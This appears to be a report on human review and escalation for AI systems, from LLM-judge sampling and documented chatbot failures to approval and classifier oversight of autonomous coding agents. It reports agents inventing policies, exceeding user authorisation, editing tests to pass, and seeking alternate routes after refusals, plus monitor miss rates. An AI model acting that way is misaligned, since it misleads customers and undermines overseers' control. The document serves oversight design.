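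Leaving the judge uncorrected is riskier when a firm compares two versions of its AI agent. If the new version writes longer answers and the judge scores longer answers higher, the new version's score will rise even if it makes just as many mistakes. In simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tests on uncorrected scores found differences where none existed, while corrected tests kept false findings at the expected rate.

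### Reading what the judge passed

At a flag rate of 6.0%, the judge flags 6,000 conversations a month, three times as many as people can review. The firm might therefore look only for serious faults and raise the cut-off until the judge flags 1,000. Reviewers read all 1,000 and find 200 faults. A manager who counted only these faults would report a fault rate of 0.2%.

The firm still has time to read about 1,000 more conversations. It picks 990 at random from the 99,000 that the judge did not flag, or one in 100, and reviewers find three faults. At that rate, the unflagged conversations contain about 300 faults. Including those in flagged conversations, the total is about 500, so 60% of the faults are in conversations that the judge did not flag.

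The calculation is an example of inverse-probability weighting. Let π be the probability that a conversation is selected for review. Each fault that reviewers find counts as 1/π faults:

200 × 1/1 + 3 × 1/0.01 = 500

A faulty conversation with a one in 100 chance of review adds 100 to the total if reviewers read it and nothing if they don't, so on average it adds exactly one. The same method works with more than two review rates. A firm could review every conversation with a very high risk score, 10% of those in the middle and 1% of the rest, then count each faulty conversation it finds as 1, 10 or 100 respectively. The firm has to know each conversation's chance of review, and none of those chances can be zero, because weighting can't account for conversations that had no chance of review.

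The estimate of 300 faults in unflagged conversations is uncertain because it is based on only three observed faults. The 95% range is about 60 to 880, so the judge may have caught anywhere from 19% to 76% of all faults. Even this rough estimate is a reason to investigate, and it is more informative than the 200 faults in flagged conversations, which don't show how many the judge missed.

If the firm cared only about measuring the total, it would do best to move most of its reviews to unflagged conversations, dividing the 1,990 reviews into about 140 flagged and 1,850 unflagged. This would reduce the margin of error by about a quarter, but reviewers would find only about 33 faults instead of 203. Most firms would rather help the other 170 customers. Still, it would be a mistake to use every review on flagged conversations just because reviewers are 66 times as likely to find a fault there.

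The three unflagged faults are also useful, despite being few, because they show what the judge misses. If two of them involve customers who switched between languages, the firm can add a question to the scorecard, search old transcripts for similar cases and contact the customers.

Reviewers should not know which conversations the judge flagged, because they might look harder for faults in those and skim the rest. Mixing flagged and unflagged conversations also means that about 10% of the conversations they read are faulty. In a separate pile of unflagged conversations, only 0.3% would be faulty, and people tend to miss faults that are so rare.

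### When the riskiest case is not the best one to read

Judges usually rank conversations by how likely they are to contain a fault. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that a reviewer should also consider whether reading the case would do any good. They score each answer as

review value = chance it is wrong × ease of correction × harm ÷ cost of review

Ease of correction runs from 0 to 1. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the AI agent was curt in one chat. An apology now would help little, so ease of correction is 0.1, and with harm of £20 the score is £1.80 per review. Another chat has a 30% chance of containing a wrong refund deadline, but the true deadline is two weeks away and one message could correct the mistake. With ease of correction at 0.9 and harm of £50, this chat scores £13.50 and ranks above the curt one, whereas a queue ranked by risk would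 put the curt chat first.

To test the idea, Park and colleagues built a set of 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them wrong. They planted five kinds of error, including altered numbers, which a reviewer can correct from the source, and overstated scope, which has no single obvious correction. They compared two queues with a budget of 144 reviews. One ranked answers by risk, while the other also used estimates of harm and ease of correction.

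The review-value queue left 60.0% of wrong answers unreviewed, the minimum the budget allowed, and the risk queue left 60.5%. But the risk queue selected only about 43 answers that could be corrected from the source, compared with about 102 for the review-value queue. After corrections, the risk queue left 88.1% of wrong answers uncorrected and the review-value queue left 71.6%.

Despite this gain, the share of errors left unreviewed, weighted by severity, rose from 55% to 67%, because some of the most serious errors were hard to correct and moved down the queue. A contact centre might still want a person to see those cases, if only to compensate the customer or stop the AI agent from handling similar ones.

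The benchmark also somewhat favours the idea. Park and colleagues set the values for harm and ease of correction themselves, and the types of error that counted as correctable in the results were mostly those they had marked as easy to correct. When they raised the two components of ease of correction by 0.2 for every type of error, the advantage disappeared. No human reviewers took part, so the test does not show how much a person could repair.

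The formula also values only the answer under review, but a contact centre can use one review to prevent later faults. The curt chat might reveal an instruction that makes the AI agent curt with thousands of customers, and then reading it could be worth far more than £1.80. The firm should count that future harm too, but it can only guess at it until someone reads the chat.

In one run of the benchmark, the review-value queue selected 56 of the 60 answers with altered numbers and none of the 60 that overstated their scope. A contact centre that relied only on such a queue could correct most of its wrong prices but miss its AI agent's exaggerated claims about what a warranty covers. If the centre chose some of the conversations for review at random, reviewers would have a chance to notice those claims.

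## Documented failures and how they were found

Six published cases are documented well enough to show who noticed the fault and how long that took. In some, no escalation trigger fired when a customer needed a person. In others, no person was free, reviewers scored the wrong things, or the organisation counted a failure as a success in its figures. Two of the six concern government phone lines that rely heavily on human staff. Governments audit these services and publish the results, which companies rarely do for their AI agents.

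### No trigger fired

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to a page with the actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the refund within a week, and was still emailing the airline in February. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), 89 days after the conversation a representative who had received a screenshot of the chat admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot.

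Air Canada argued before the tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, that it was not liable for what its representatives, including a chatbot, told customers. The tribunal disagreed and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages. (The fares and taxes listed in the decision give damages of $670.88, but the decision contains two addition errors of $10 each.) It is not known how many other passengers got the same answer.

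A topic trigger for bereavement would have sent Moffatt to a person, but that person might not have corrected the false answer. Moffatt phoned the airline the same day to ask how large the discount was, and there is no evidence that the representative mentioned the rule about claims after travel. Sampled review had a better chance of catching the error, because the correct policy was one click away from the false answer and any reviewer who compared the two would have seen the conflict.

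The coding tool Cursor had a similar problem in April 2025, but it was discovered much faster. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the software had started logging users out when they switched devices. Customers who asked why got an email from "Sam" saying this was expected under a new login policy. Sam was an AI agent that had made up the policy. After a user posted the reply on Reddit, others took it as official and announced that they were cancelling their subscriptions. A company representative corrected it there three hours later, according to the technology news site dev.ua. Cofounder Michael Truell apologised and wrote that the company was investigating a bug that logged users out. Neither account gives the number of customers who received the false answer or cancelled.

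Random review would have been very unlikely to find the error in under three hours. A better safeguard would have been to bar the AI agent from announcing a policy unless it could cite a document containing it. The firm could also have set a trigger for when several customers reported the same unexplained problem on one day. Sam's answer was especially harmful because it presented a bug as intended behaviour, so customers who believed it had no reason to report the bug again.

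In the Meta case, the AI system could change accounts as well as answer questions. When Meta (2026) launched its AI support assistant worldwide in March, it listed password resets among the assistant's tasks and had begun offering the assistant to some people who could not log in. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, an AI-assisted tool for recovering Instagram accounts did not properly check that the email address a person gave belonged to the account, so it sent password reset links to strangers. Accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, stayed safe.

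The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected. The breach began on 17 April, and Meta discovered it 44 days later, on 31 May. Meta's letter describes its count for Nebraska as an upper bound, because some of the resets may have come from the real owners, and the total is probably an upper bound too. The stolen accounts included those of the cosmetics chain Sephora and the archived Obama White House, according to MacRumors (2026). Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* cites a report that users of the messaging service Telegram had been discussing the flaw since March, which would mean outsiders knew of it more than two months before Meta did.

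Meta says the AI tool "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in a separate part of the code. This may be true, and a more capable model might have made no difference. But a human representative who received such requests all day would probably have become suspicious, and there is no sign that the tool ever passed any of them to a person. Sending a reset link to an unfamiliar address is risky, so Meta could have required a person's approval, or at least confirmation from the old address.

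Sampled review would have caught the hijackings only if reviewers had checked account records as well as conversations. At an average of 460 hijacked accounts a day, a 2% random sample would have included about nine. But a reviewer who read only the conversation would have seen someone ask for a reset and get one. Comparing each reset address with the address on file would have exposed the fault on the first day, and software can make that comparison for every case.

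Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the breach, cancelled the outstanding links and made affected users prove their identity. It promised to review similar systems and to repair the check before relaunching the tool. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that attackers were still taking over accounts a day after Meta declared the problem solved.

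### Nobody was available

Some owners of stolen Instagram accounts then could not get them back through the AI, and MacRumors reports that they had no option to speak with a person.

The evidence in the Commonwealth Bank of Australia case points to a mistake in planning, though the case is often described as a failure of AI. In July 2025 the bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, and planned to replace 45 of them with an AI voice bot on its inquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said AI had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, which the union denied, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. In the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, members describe rising call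 volumes, offers of overtime and team leaders sent to answer phones.

The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank reversed the 45 cuts. The bank told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that it had not adequately considered "all relevant business considerations". It apologised and let the employees stay, move to another role or leave with a payment.

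Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week looks too small to justify cutting 45 jobs. It works out to 44 calls a week per person, or about nine per working day. Voxjar uses 500 calls a month per representative in its staffing estimates, and at that rate about 17 people could handle 2,000 calls a week. Bank calls may take longer than average, but probably not more than twice as long.

Neither side published waiting times, and there is no evidence that the voice bot gave wrong answers. The 45 employees apparently had not left yet, so the cuts cannot have caused the overload. Staff saw evidence of the planning mistake in the phone queue before managers acknowledged it. Reading conversations would not have revealed the mistake.

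Klarna, a Swedish payments company, often appears in lists of firms that regretted replacing people with AI. Information Age reports that it rehired some of its customer service staff. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) reports that it resumed hiring. Goldman quotes the head of a security company, who attributes the change to complaints about false answers. These accounts establish that Klarna changed course, but they are poor evidence of why, and they don't give the number of customers affected or of escalations that nobody answered.

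An outage could leave a firm much shorter of staff than a planning mistake would. A firm with a containment rate of 70% would have staff for 30 of every 100 chats, and if its AI agent stopped working, all 100 would need a person at once. According to *Industry providers aimed to automate everything until the bots went down* (2026), an advertorial by the telecoms supplier Backspace Technologies, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on 3 September 2026. Claude's lasted nearly three hours and ChatGPT's just over two. The advertorial names no firm whose customers lost contact.

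### The fault was outside the scorecard

The Canada Revenue Agency reviewed far more calls than most contact centres do but missed how often its staff gave wrong answers. Auditors for the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* phoned the agency 167 times between February and May 2025 with general tax and benefit questions. Staff answered correctly 17% of the time on individual taxes, 54% on business taxes and 56% on benefits. The agency's own reviewers had checked over 130,000 calls in the latest financial year, about five per representative each month, and rated them 94% accurate.

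In the Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), officials explain the gap by the type of call. About 80% of calls concern the caller's own account, and staff handle these much better than the general questions that the auditors asked. This explains only part of it. According to the agency's briefing notes, the 94% covers all the reviewed calls. Even if staff had answered every account question correctly, and general questions as well as they answered the auditors' questions on benefits, overall accuracy would have been only

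0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 56% ≈ 91%

So the reviewers probably passed many wrong answers. However, the agency said in its opening remarks to the committee that 94% was the accuracy of account calls alone. If that is right, the reviewers may have scored those calls correctly, but the agency's headline figure left out the calls that went worst.

The audit has limits too. If only 50 of the 167 calls were about individual taxes, the margin of error on the 17% would be about ten points. The auditors' questions may also have been harder than usual. But neither limit could plausibly turn 17% into a good result.

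The scorecard is the most likely reason the agency's reviews did not lead to better answers. Less than 9% of a representative's evaluation score depended on accuracy, so someone who gave wrong answers all month could still score above 90%. Reviewing more calls with the same scorecard would not have fixed this. Just over ten million calls reached staff that year. If a fifth of them were general questions and the auditors' results were typical, between 0.9 and 1.7 million callers got a wrong answer.

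The agency's rule-based chatbot, Charlie, had been online since February 2020 and had cost more than $18 million, as iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025) reports. The auditors tested it too and found it correct only about a third of the time, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025). That was still about twice the staff's score on individual taxes. If the questions were comparable, escalating a question about individual taxes from Charlie to a person would have made a wrong answer more likely.

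The agency accepted the findings and promised to give accuracy more weight, with a review of its evaluation system due by September 2026. It could already report better access, answering 70% of calls in mid-September 2025, up from 37% around the start of July. Those figures do not measure whether the answers had improved.

### The figures counted failure as success

In June 2025 the US Social Security Administration reported an "average speed of answer" of 13.3 minutes on its national phone line. Callers who stayed on hold that month waited an average of 64.5 minutes, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). Both numbers are correct, because the agency offers a callback when the expected wait is over five minutes and counts everyone who accepts the first offer as having waited zero minutes. If about one caller in five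 stayed on hold for 64.5 minutes and the rest counted as zero, the average would be about 13 minutes.

The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025) reports callback waits and unserved calls that the agency's waiting times leave out. In the financial year that ended in September 2025, callbacks took an average of two and a half hours in the worst month. Another 25 million calls ended without service because the caller gave up, missed the callback or met a full queue, or because the agency cancelled the callback at the end of the day.

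The agency counted 68 million callers as served, and automation handled about half of them, at almost 2.9 million calls a month. Only people who had spoken with an employee were offered a survey after the call. Of those who responded, 87% reported that the first contact had resolved their issue. There is no such figure for callers who spoke only to the automated system. Those callers could leave comments on the agency's website, but someone who had just failed to get help by phone might not do so. The automated total may also be too high, because until April 2025 the agency counted the system's responses instead of calls. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, reports that automation handled 1.6 million of about 5.1 million calls in September 2025, after the correction, and that the agency considers its phone bot a big success. KFF Health News found complaints about the bot on the agency's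 Facebook page.

Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the Social Security Administration's phone service in June 2025 and requested the audit in July. The inspector general published it in December and found the agency's figures accurate by its own definitions. The agency's *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025) presented this as a vindication. The average wait for people who stayed on hold did fall, from 51 minutes in October 2024 to 19 minutes in September 2025. Much of the late improvement coincided with a staffing change in July, when about 1,000 employees a day from local offices began to help with calls and the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 to 7.5 minutes.

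Meta's measures may have had a similar weakness. Meta reported in March that most people who gave feedback on its support assistant had a positive experience. Such feedback was unlikely to reveal a hijacking, because the real owner took no part in the conversation. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) had also reported that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts rose by more than 30% in the United States and Canada. If Meta counts a recovery whenever someone resets the password and logs in, it would have counted each later hijacking as a success.

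### Why the worst faults may never become public

The six cases came to light because somebody had a clue that the organisation had missed or ignored.

| Case | Who noticed | What gave it away | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | A passenger | The airline would not pay the refund | 89 days from the chat to the admission |
| Cursor | Users, then a company representative | Users objected in public to the invented policy | About three hours from the post to the correction |
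| Meta | Account owners and outside researchers | Owners lost their accounts | 44 days from the first breach to discovery |
| Commonwealth Bank | Staff and their union | Calls kept rising | About a month from the announcement to the reversal |
| Canada Revenue Agency | Auditors | They compared answers with the correct ones | Unknown |
| Social Security | A senator, then auditors | Published waits looked too short | Six months from the first questions to the audit |

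No published account credits any of these discoveries to an organisation's routine review of conversations. That is weak evidence against review, because a firm that finds a fault in its own sample usually corrects it without telling anyone. The news outlets 404 Media and TechCrunch first reported the hijackings, according to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, but Meta's letter does not explain how the company found out.

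The more important gap is faults that customers cannot see. Moffatt discovered the chatbot's error only because Air Canada refused a refund claim based on it. If the chatbot had said that the airline had no bereavement fares, Moffatt would have paid full price and probably never learned of the mistake. Cursor's invented policy became public because it angered users who were programmers and spent time on public forums. An invented policy that nobody minded could have lasted for months.

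A hypothetical example shows how much this distorts the public record. Suppose an AI agent makes 1,000 errors that customers can see and 1,000 that they can't. Customers eventually notice 30% of the visible errors and 1% of the hidden ones, and journalists report the same fraction of the noticed errors of each kind. Visible errors would then make up 97% of public cases (300 of every 310), despite being only half of all errors. Even with 10,000 hidden errors, visible ones would make up 75% of public cases. News stories therefore cannot show how common hidden errors are. They also cannot show how often AI agents fail overall, because nobody reports the conversations that went well. Lists of companies that rehired staff have the same problem, because they rarely include firms that cut staff without trouble.

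The Canadian auditors were the exception because they asked questions and checked the answers instead of waiting for complaints. They found many more errors than the agency's own accuracy figure had suggested. A firm can test an AI agent the same way far more cheaply, by asking it several hundred questions each time the firm changes the model or the help pages. One question about refunds after travel would have exposed Air Canada's false answer, and one reset request from an unfamiliar address would have exposed Meta's missing check. Cursor's error would have been harder to anticipate, because a tester would have needed to ask about a login problem that the company did not yet know it had.

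## Escalation when AI agents act on their own

An AI agent in a contact centre mostly talks, and the customer may object to a wrong answer. Agents that write software, operate other programs or spend money take long series of actions that nobody may be watching, and a single action can delete a database or pay the wrong supplier. For these agents, escalation usually means that a person decides whether to allow one proposed action, without taking over the whole task.

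Most of the public evidence is about two programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and comes from the companies that sell them. Programming is also easier to oversee than most work. Version control, which stores earlier versions of every file, makes many mistakes easy to undo.

### Three ways to stop an agent

The simplest form of escalation is for the agent to stop and ask. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic's study of its own usage data, found that on the most complex tasks Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it. The software company Cosmic puts the rates at 16.4% and 7.1% of turns. According to Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*, 35% of Claude Code's stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information and 13% to clarify a vague request.

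Such questions take little of a person's time, but an agent that overlooks an ambiguity won't ask about it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the company's computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though the job might have belonged to someone else.

A fixed rule requires approval for certain actions, however confident the agent is. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex starts with network access off and works in a sandbox, a restricted area that usually covers only the current project. The operating system enforces these limits, so they apply whatever the agent concludes. But an agent can stay within its limits and still do the wrong thing. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, described agents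 that did more than asked without leaving the permitted workspace.

A second model can also review proposed actions and refer doubtful ones to a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit the current project freely, but most riskier actions go to a classifier. A quick check flags anything suspicious, and a slower check with written reasoning decides whether to block it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to a bad decision. After a block, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system escalates to a person.

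In Anthropic's tests, the two checks together wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. They missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, though with so few cases the true rate could be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

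Review by a model is already normal practice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, unless the user had chosen another setting, new sessions on its individual and team plans would use auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions.

### What a million actions a day would require

Suppose a firm's agents take one million actions a day and escalate 0.1% of them, or 1,000 cases. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 167 hours a day, or about 21 full eight-hour shifts. To cover seven days a week with people who work five, the firm would need about 29 reviewers, before allowing for holidays or busy hours.

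Even 0.1% is a low rate if people have to approve every risky action. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex in use at OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval. A model reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The table applies these proportions to a million actions.

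| What people decide | Cases a day | Hours at ten minutes each | Shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action outside the sandbox | 72,000 | 12,000 | 1,500 |
| 0.1% of all actions | 1,000 | 167 | 21 |
| Only what remains after model review | 300 | 50 | 6 |

A firm could review all 72,000 cases with 25 shifts if reviewers spent ten seconds on each, but ten seconds is rarely enough to find out what a command will do.

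Model review saves this much work only if the agent recovers from most blocks by itself. If a classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of a million actions a day and sent each one to a person, reviewers would get about 4,000 false alarms, or 83 shifts of work. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous. With a miss rate of 17%, the classifier would block 83 dangerous actions a day and let 17 through, and only 2% of the blocked actions would be dangerous.

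### Decisions before irreversible actions

Later review is enough when a mistake is easy to undo. Claude Code's agent can edit project files without prior review because the user can restore the old version. But nobody can take back an email that a customer has read or a password that an agent has published, so the decision to allow such actions has to come before the agent takes them.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* estimates that 0.8% of actions appear irreversible. That would be 8,000 in a million actions, and at ten minutes each, people would need 167 eight-hour shifts to decide on them all. A firm with 21 shifts could have people decide on only one in eight. It would have to forbid some of the others, leave some to a model, and make as many as possible reversible, for example by holding payments until the evening or keeping deleted files for 30 days.

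Waiting for approval also delays the task. If a task takes 400 actions and 7.2% of them need approval, the agent stops about 29 times. If the user takes five minutes to respond each time, the agent spends almost two and a half hours waiting. The earlier threshold formula should count this delay along with the reviewer's time, which means an action must be riskier to be worth holding.

Delays can also make people remove the safeguard. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users switch to a mode without a sandbox, or write broad rules that let commands run outside it. A sizable minority of users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", even though such commands can do almost anything.

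An approval may also be out of date by the time the agent acts, as Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026) point out in *BLINDSPOT*. A manager might approve a payment at noon, and the supplier's bank details might change before the agent sends it at three. The payment system should therefore compare the details with the approved ones just before it pays. If nobody answers a request to do something irreversible, the system should treat the silence as a refusal. Similarly, if Claude Code is running unattended and reaches the limit on blocked actions, it ends the process because it has nobody to ask.

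### Which reviews improve the result

Reviewers usually get the doubtful cases, so comparing reviewed actions with unreviewed ones is a poor way to tell whether review helps. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, solved this problem by assigning reviews at random. They used a simulated shop in which an AI agent looks up customers' accounts and changes their orders. One version ran on GPT-5 nano and the other on Claude Haiku 5.5, both small models.

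Each time the agent proposed a tool call, such as cancelling an order, the software either carried it out directly or sent it to a reviewer, with equal probability. The reviewer, another model called GPT-6 Luna, could approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer, but could not search the shop's database. Each agent completed 2,280 runs. The researchers measured how a review at one point changed the chance that the whole task succeeded.

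Review helped GPT-5 nano with both look-ups and changes. The gains were clear when the agent was identifying a customer, retrieving or cancelling an order, or changing an order's items. For catalogue searches and changes of payment method, the effect could have been zero. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing look-ups made almost no difference on average, but reviewing requests for account details helped.

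An agent that retrieves the wrong order may then cancel it, which may help explain the benefit for look-ups even though they change nothing in the database. A rule that holds only changes for approval would catch the mistaken look-up late, if at all.

Sawarni and colleagues warn that review can also harm performance, for example when the reviewer replaces a correct call with a wrong one. But the retail effects they describe were positive or close to zero. In a second test, on a simulated phone, some estimates were too imprecise to rule out substantial harm. Reviewing calls to a tool that converts dates into timestamps raised the agent's score by 6.9 points, plus or minus 5.7. But the test covered 49 overlapping groups of calls, so two or three such results would be likely by chance alone.

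Interventions clearly did harm in a third test, which was designed to measure it. An agent running on Qwen3.5 Flash tried to solve programming problems, and after each failure it received either a neutral note or one encouraging it to break the rules by editing the tests. The bad advice raised rule-breaking by 3.3 percentage points after the first failed attempt and by 9.4 points after the fifth, when the agent had one attempt left. The margins of error overlap, so the difference between these two increases may be due to chance. Still, an agent running out of attempts may be especially easy to mislead, whether by an attacker or by a mistaken reviewer.

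The retail reviewer was a much stronger model than the agents, so the gains might be smaller with better agents or tired human reviewers. A firm could run the same experiment on its own reversible actions to find which reviews make no difference and drop them.

### When reviewers are less reliable

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calculated how much human review an AI system needs to reach a given level of accuracy. The researchers gave 16 systems 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system stated its confidence in its answers, and those with confidence below a cut-off went to a person. They chose the cut-offs on half the cases and tested them on the other half.

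Chatrath and colleagues assumed that human reviewers would get 90% of escalated cases right, rather than having people review them. Across 496 combinations of system and accuracy target, with 31 targets per system, an average of 53.0% of cases were escalated. When they lowered the assumed success rate to 80%, the average rose to 76.3%, and every case was escalated in 311 of the combinations.

A simple example shows why the effect is so large. Suppose an agent is right on 75% of the cases it keeps, and the firm wants 78% of all cases to be right. If a share e goes to people who are right 90% of the time, the firm needs

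0.75 × (1 − e) + 0.90 × e = 0.78

which gives e = 20%. If people are right only 80% of the time, e rises to 60%. Each review now raises the chance of a right answer by five points instead of 15, so the firm needs three times as many reviews.

The figure of 311 also depends on the targets, which went up to 85%. Reviewers who are right 80% of the time could not reach 85% even if they did all the work. Chatrath and colleagues also assumed the same success rate for every escalated case, but the cases an agent is unsure about are probably harder for people too.

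This result is compatible with the threshold formula, even though less reliable reviewers make escalation less worthwhile under that formula. The formula minimises cost, whereas *READY or Not* fixes an accuracy target and finds the least review that meets it. A firm with a fixed target will therefore send more work to its reviewers when they get worse. If the extra work makes them more careless, the firm will need still more reviews.

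Better confidence scores can reduce the number of cases sent to people. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy on the first half of the cases (72.8% and 72.5%). To meet a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to people. Sonnet 5 had to send only 29.6%, because its confidence scores were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But none of the 16 systems separated them very well. The probability that a right answer received a higher score than a wrong one, counting ties as half, ranged from 56% to 71%, and random scores would give 50%.

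### Whether people read what they approve

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This suggests that users approve out of habit but doesn't prove it, since most of the actions are safe and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. OpenAI's model reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests it received. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they don't approve everything automatically. However, a plan gives them more to disagree with than a routine command does.

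A better test is to plant a dangerous command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

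Habit seems to explain only part of the problem, because people missed five in six dangerous commands even early on. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful. Those who saw the most prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic used the results to justify its new default. But real users would have to do far better than these testers to match the classifier.

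Adding human approval to auto mode would have helped very little in this test. People caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% instead of 89.0%.

Evidence from real projects also suggests that approval becomes habitual. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by agents. Among those whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% became more likely to approve. They may have had good reason to trust the agents more, but the study's analysis of their comments suggests that they were also checking less. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time. Frequent prompts probably produce habitual approval, but the size of the effect is uncertain because none of these studies varied the number of prompts at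 random.

Many users stop approving individual actions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by about 750 sessions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that experienced users also interrupt more, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This may be a better use of attention, but it works only if they see a mistake before it does damage.

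User review sometimes fails because the approval prompt is unclear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the user can't tell from the command what the script will do.

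Sandboxes can remove many approval prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of an 84% reduction in Claude Code. But as *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) points out, fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones matter. Firms can also rotate reviewers, check long runs of approvals, and plant dangerous requests that are never executed, as Anthropic did.

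### Which practices carry over

Some escalation practices from contact centres apply to these agents better than others, and each requires something of both the agent and the reviewer.

| Practice | Does it carry over? | What the agent needs | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority limits | Yes | No way around the system that enforces the limit | Authority to grant exceptions, and time to examine them |
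| Thresholds by stakes | Yes, if based mainly on consequences | A way to show what an action will change | A realistic estimate of the loss, including other people's |
| Early takeover | Partly | The ability to stop without leaving half-finished changes | Enough skill to continue the task |
| Full handoff records | Yes, with a short summary for approvals | A complete log of actions and results | Access to the systems that can confirm the facts |
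| Spare human capacity | Only for a small number of cases | The ability to wait safely | Free time when cases arrive |
| An outsider's right to reach a person | It should, but needs new arrangements | A visible link to a responsible person | The power to pause the agent |

Authority limits carry over best because ordinary software can enforce them. A spending limit has to cover all of a firm's agents combined, since one agent could pass part of a purchase to another. Delegation can also hide who authorised an action. In Claude Code, a helper agent receives the main agent's instruction as if it came from the user, so auto mode checks the task before the main agent hands it over.

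Escalation thresholds should depend more on an action's consequences than on the agent's confidence, because confidence did a poor job of separating right from wrong answers in *READY or Not*. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense despite the testers' poor results, if reviewers get few such cases and enough time for each.

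Early takeover worked better than late takeover at Taobao, but representatives there only had to read a short chat. Someone who interrupts an agent halfway through converting a database may need hours to understand what it has done, and stopping halfway may be worse than finishing or never starting. The agent should therefore work in stages that each leave everything in a usable state, with a review between stages. Nobody has shown that people can take over long technical tasks as smoothly as they take over a customer's chat.

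Handoff records need the most care when the reviewer only has to approve or refuse. The summary should state the action's effect, such as "permanently deletes 4,000 customer records", and whether anyone can undo it. The agent's reasons should be listed separately, as in a customer handoff. The record should also state the purpose of a refused action. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another way to do the task after a refusal, so a reviewer who refuses one command may soon receive a different one that does the same thing.

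Spare review capacity is harder to provide for AI agents than for a contact centre, because agents that share a model or a password can all fail at once. If an expired password raised the escalation rate from 0.1% to 1% for a day, reviewers would face 10,000 cases, or 208 shifts of work. No firm will keep that many reviewers in reserve, so firms need agents that can pause without causing damage and enough reviewers to handle the urgent cases first.

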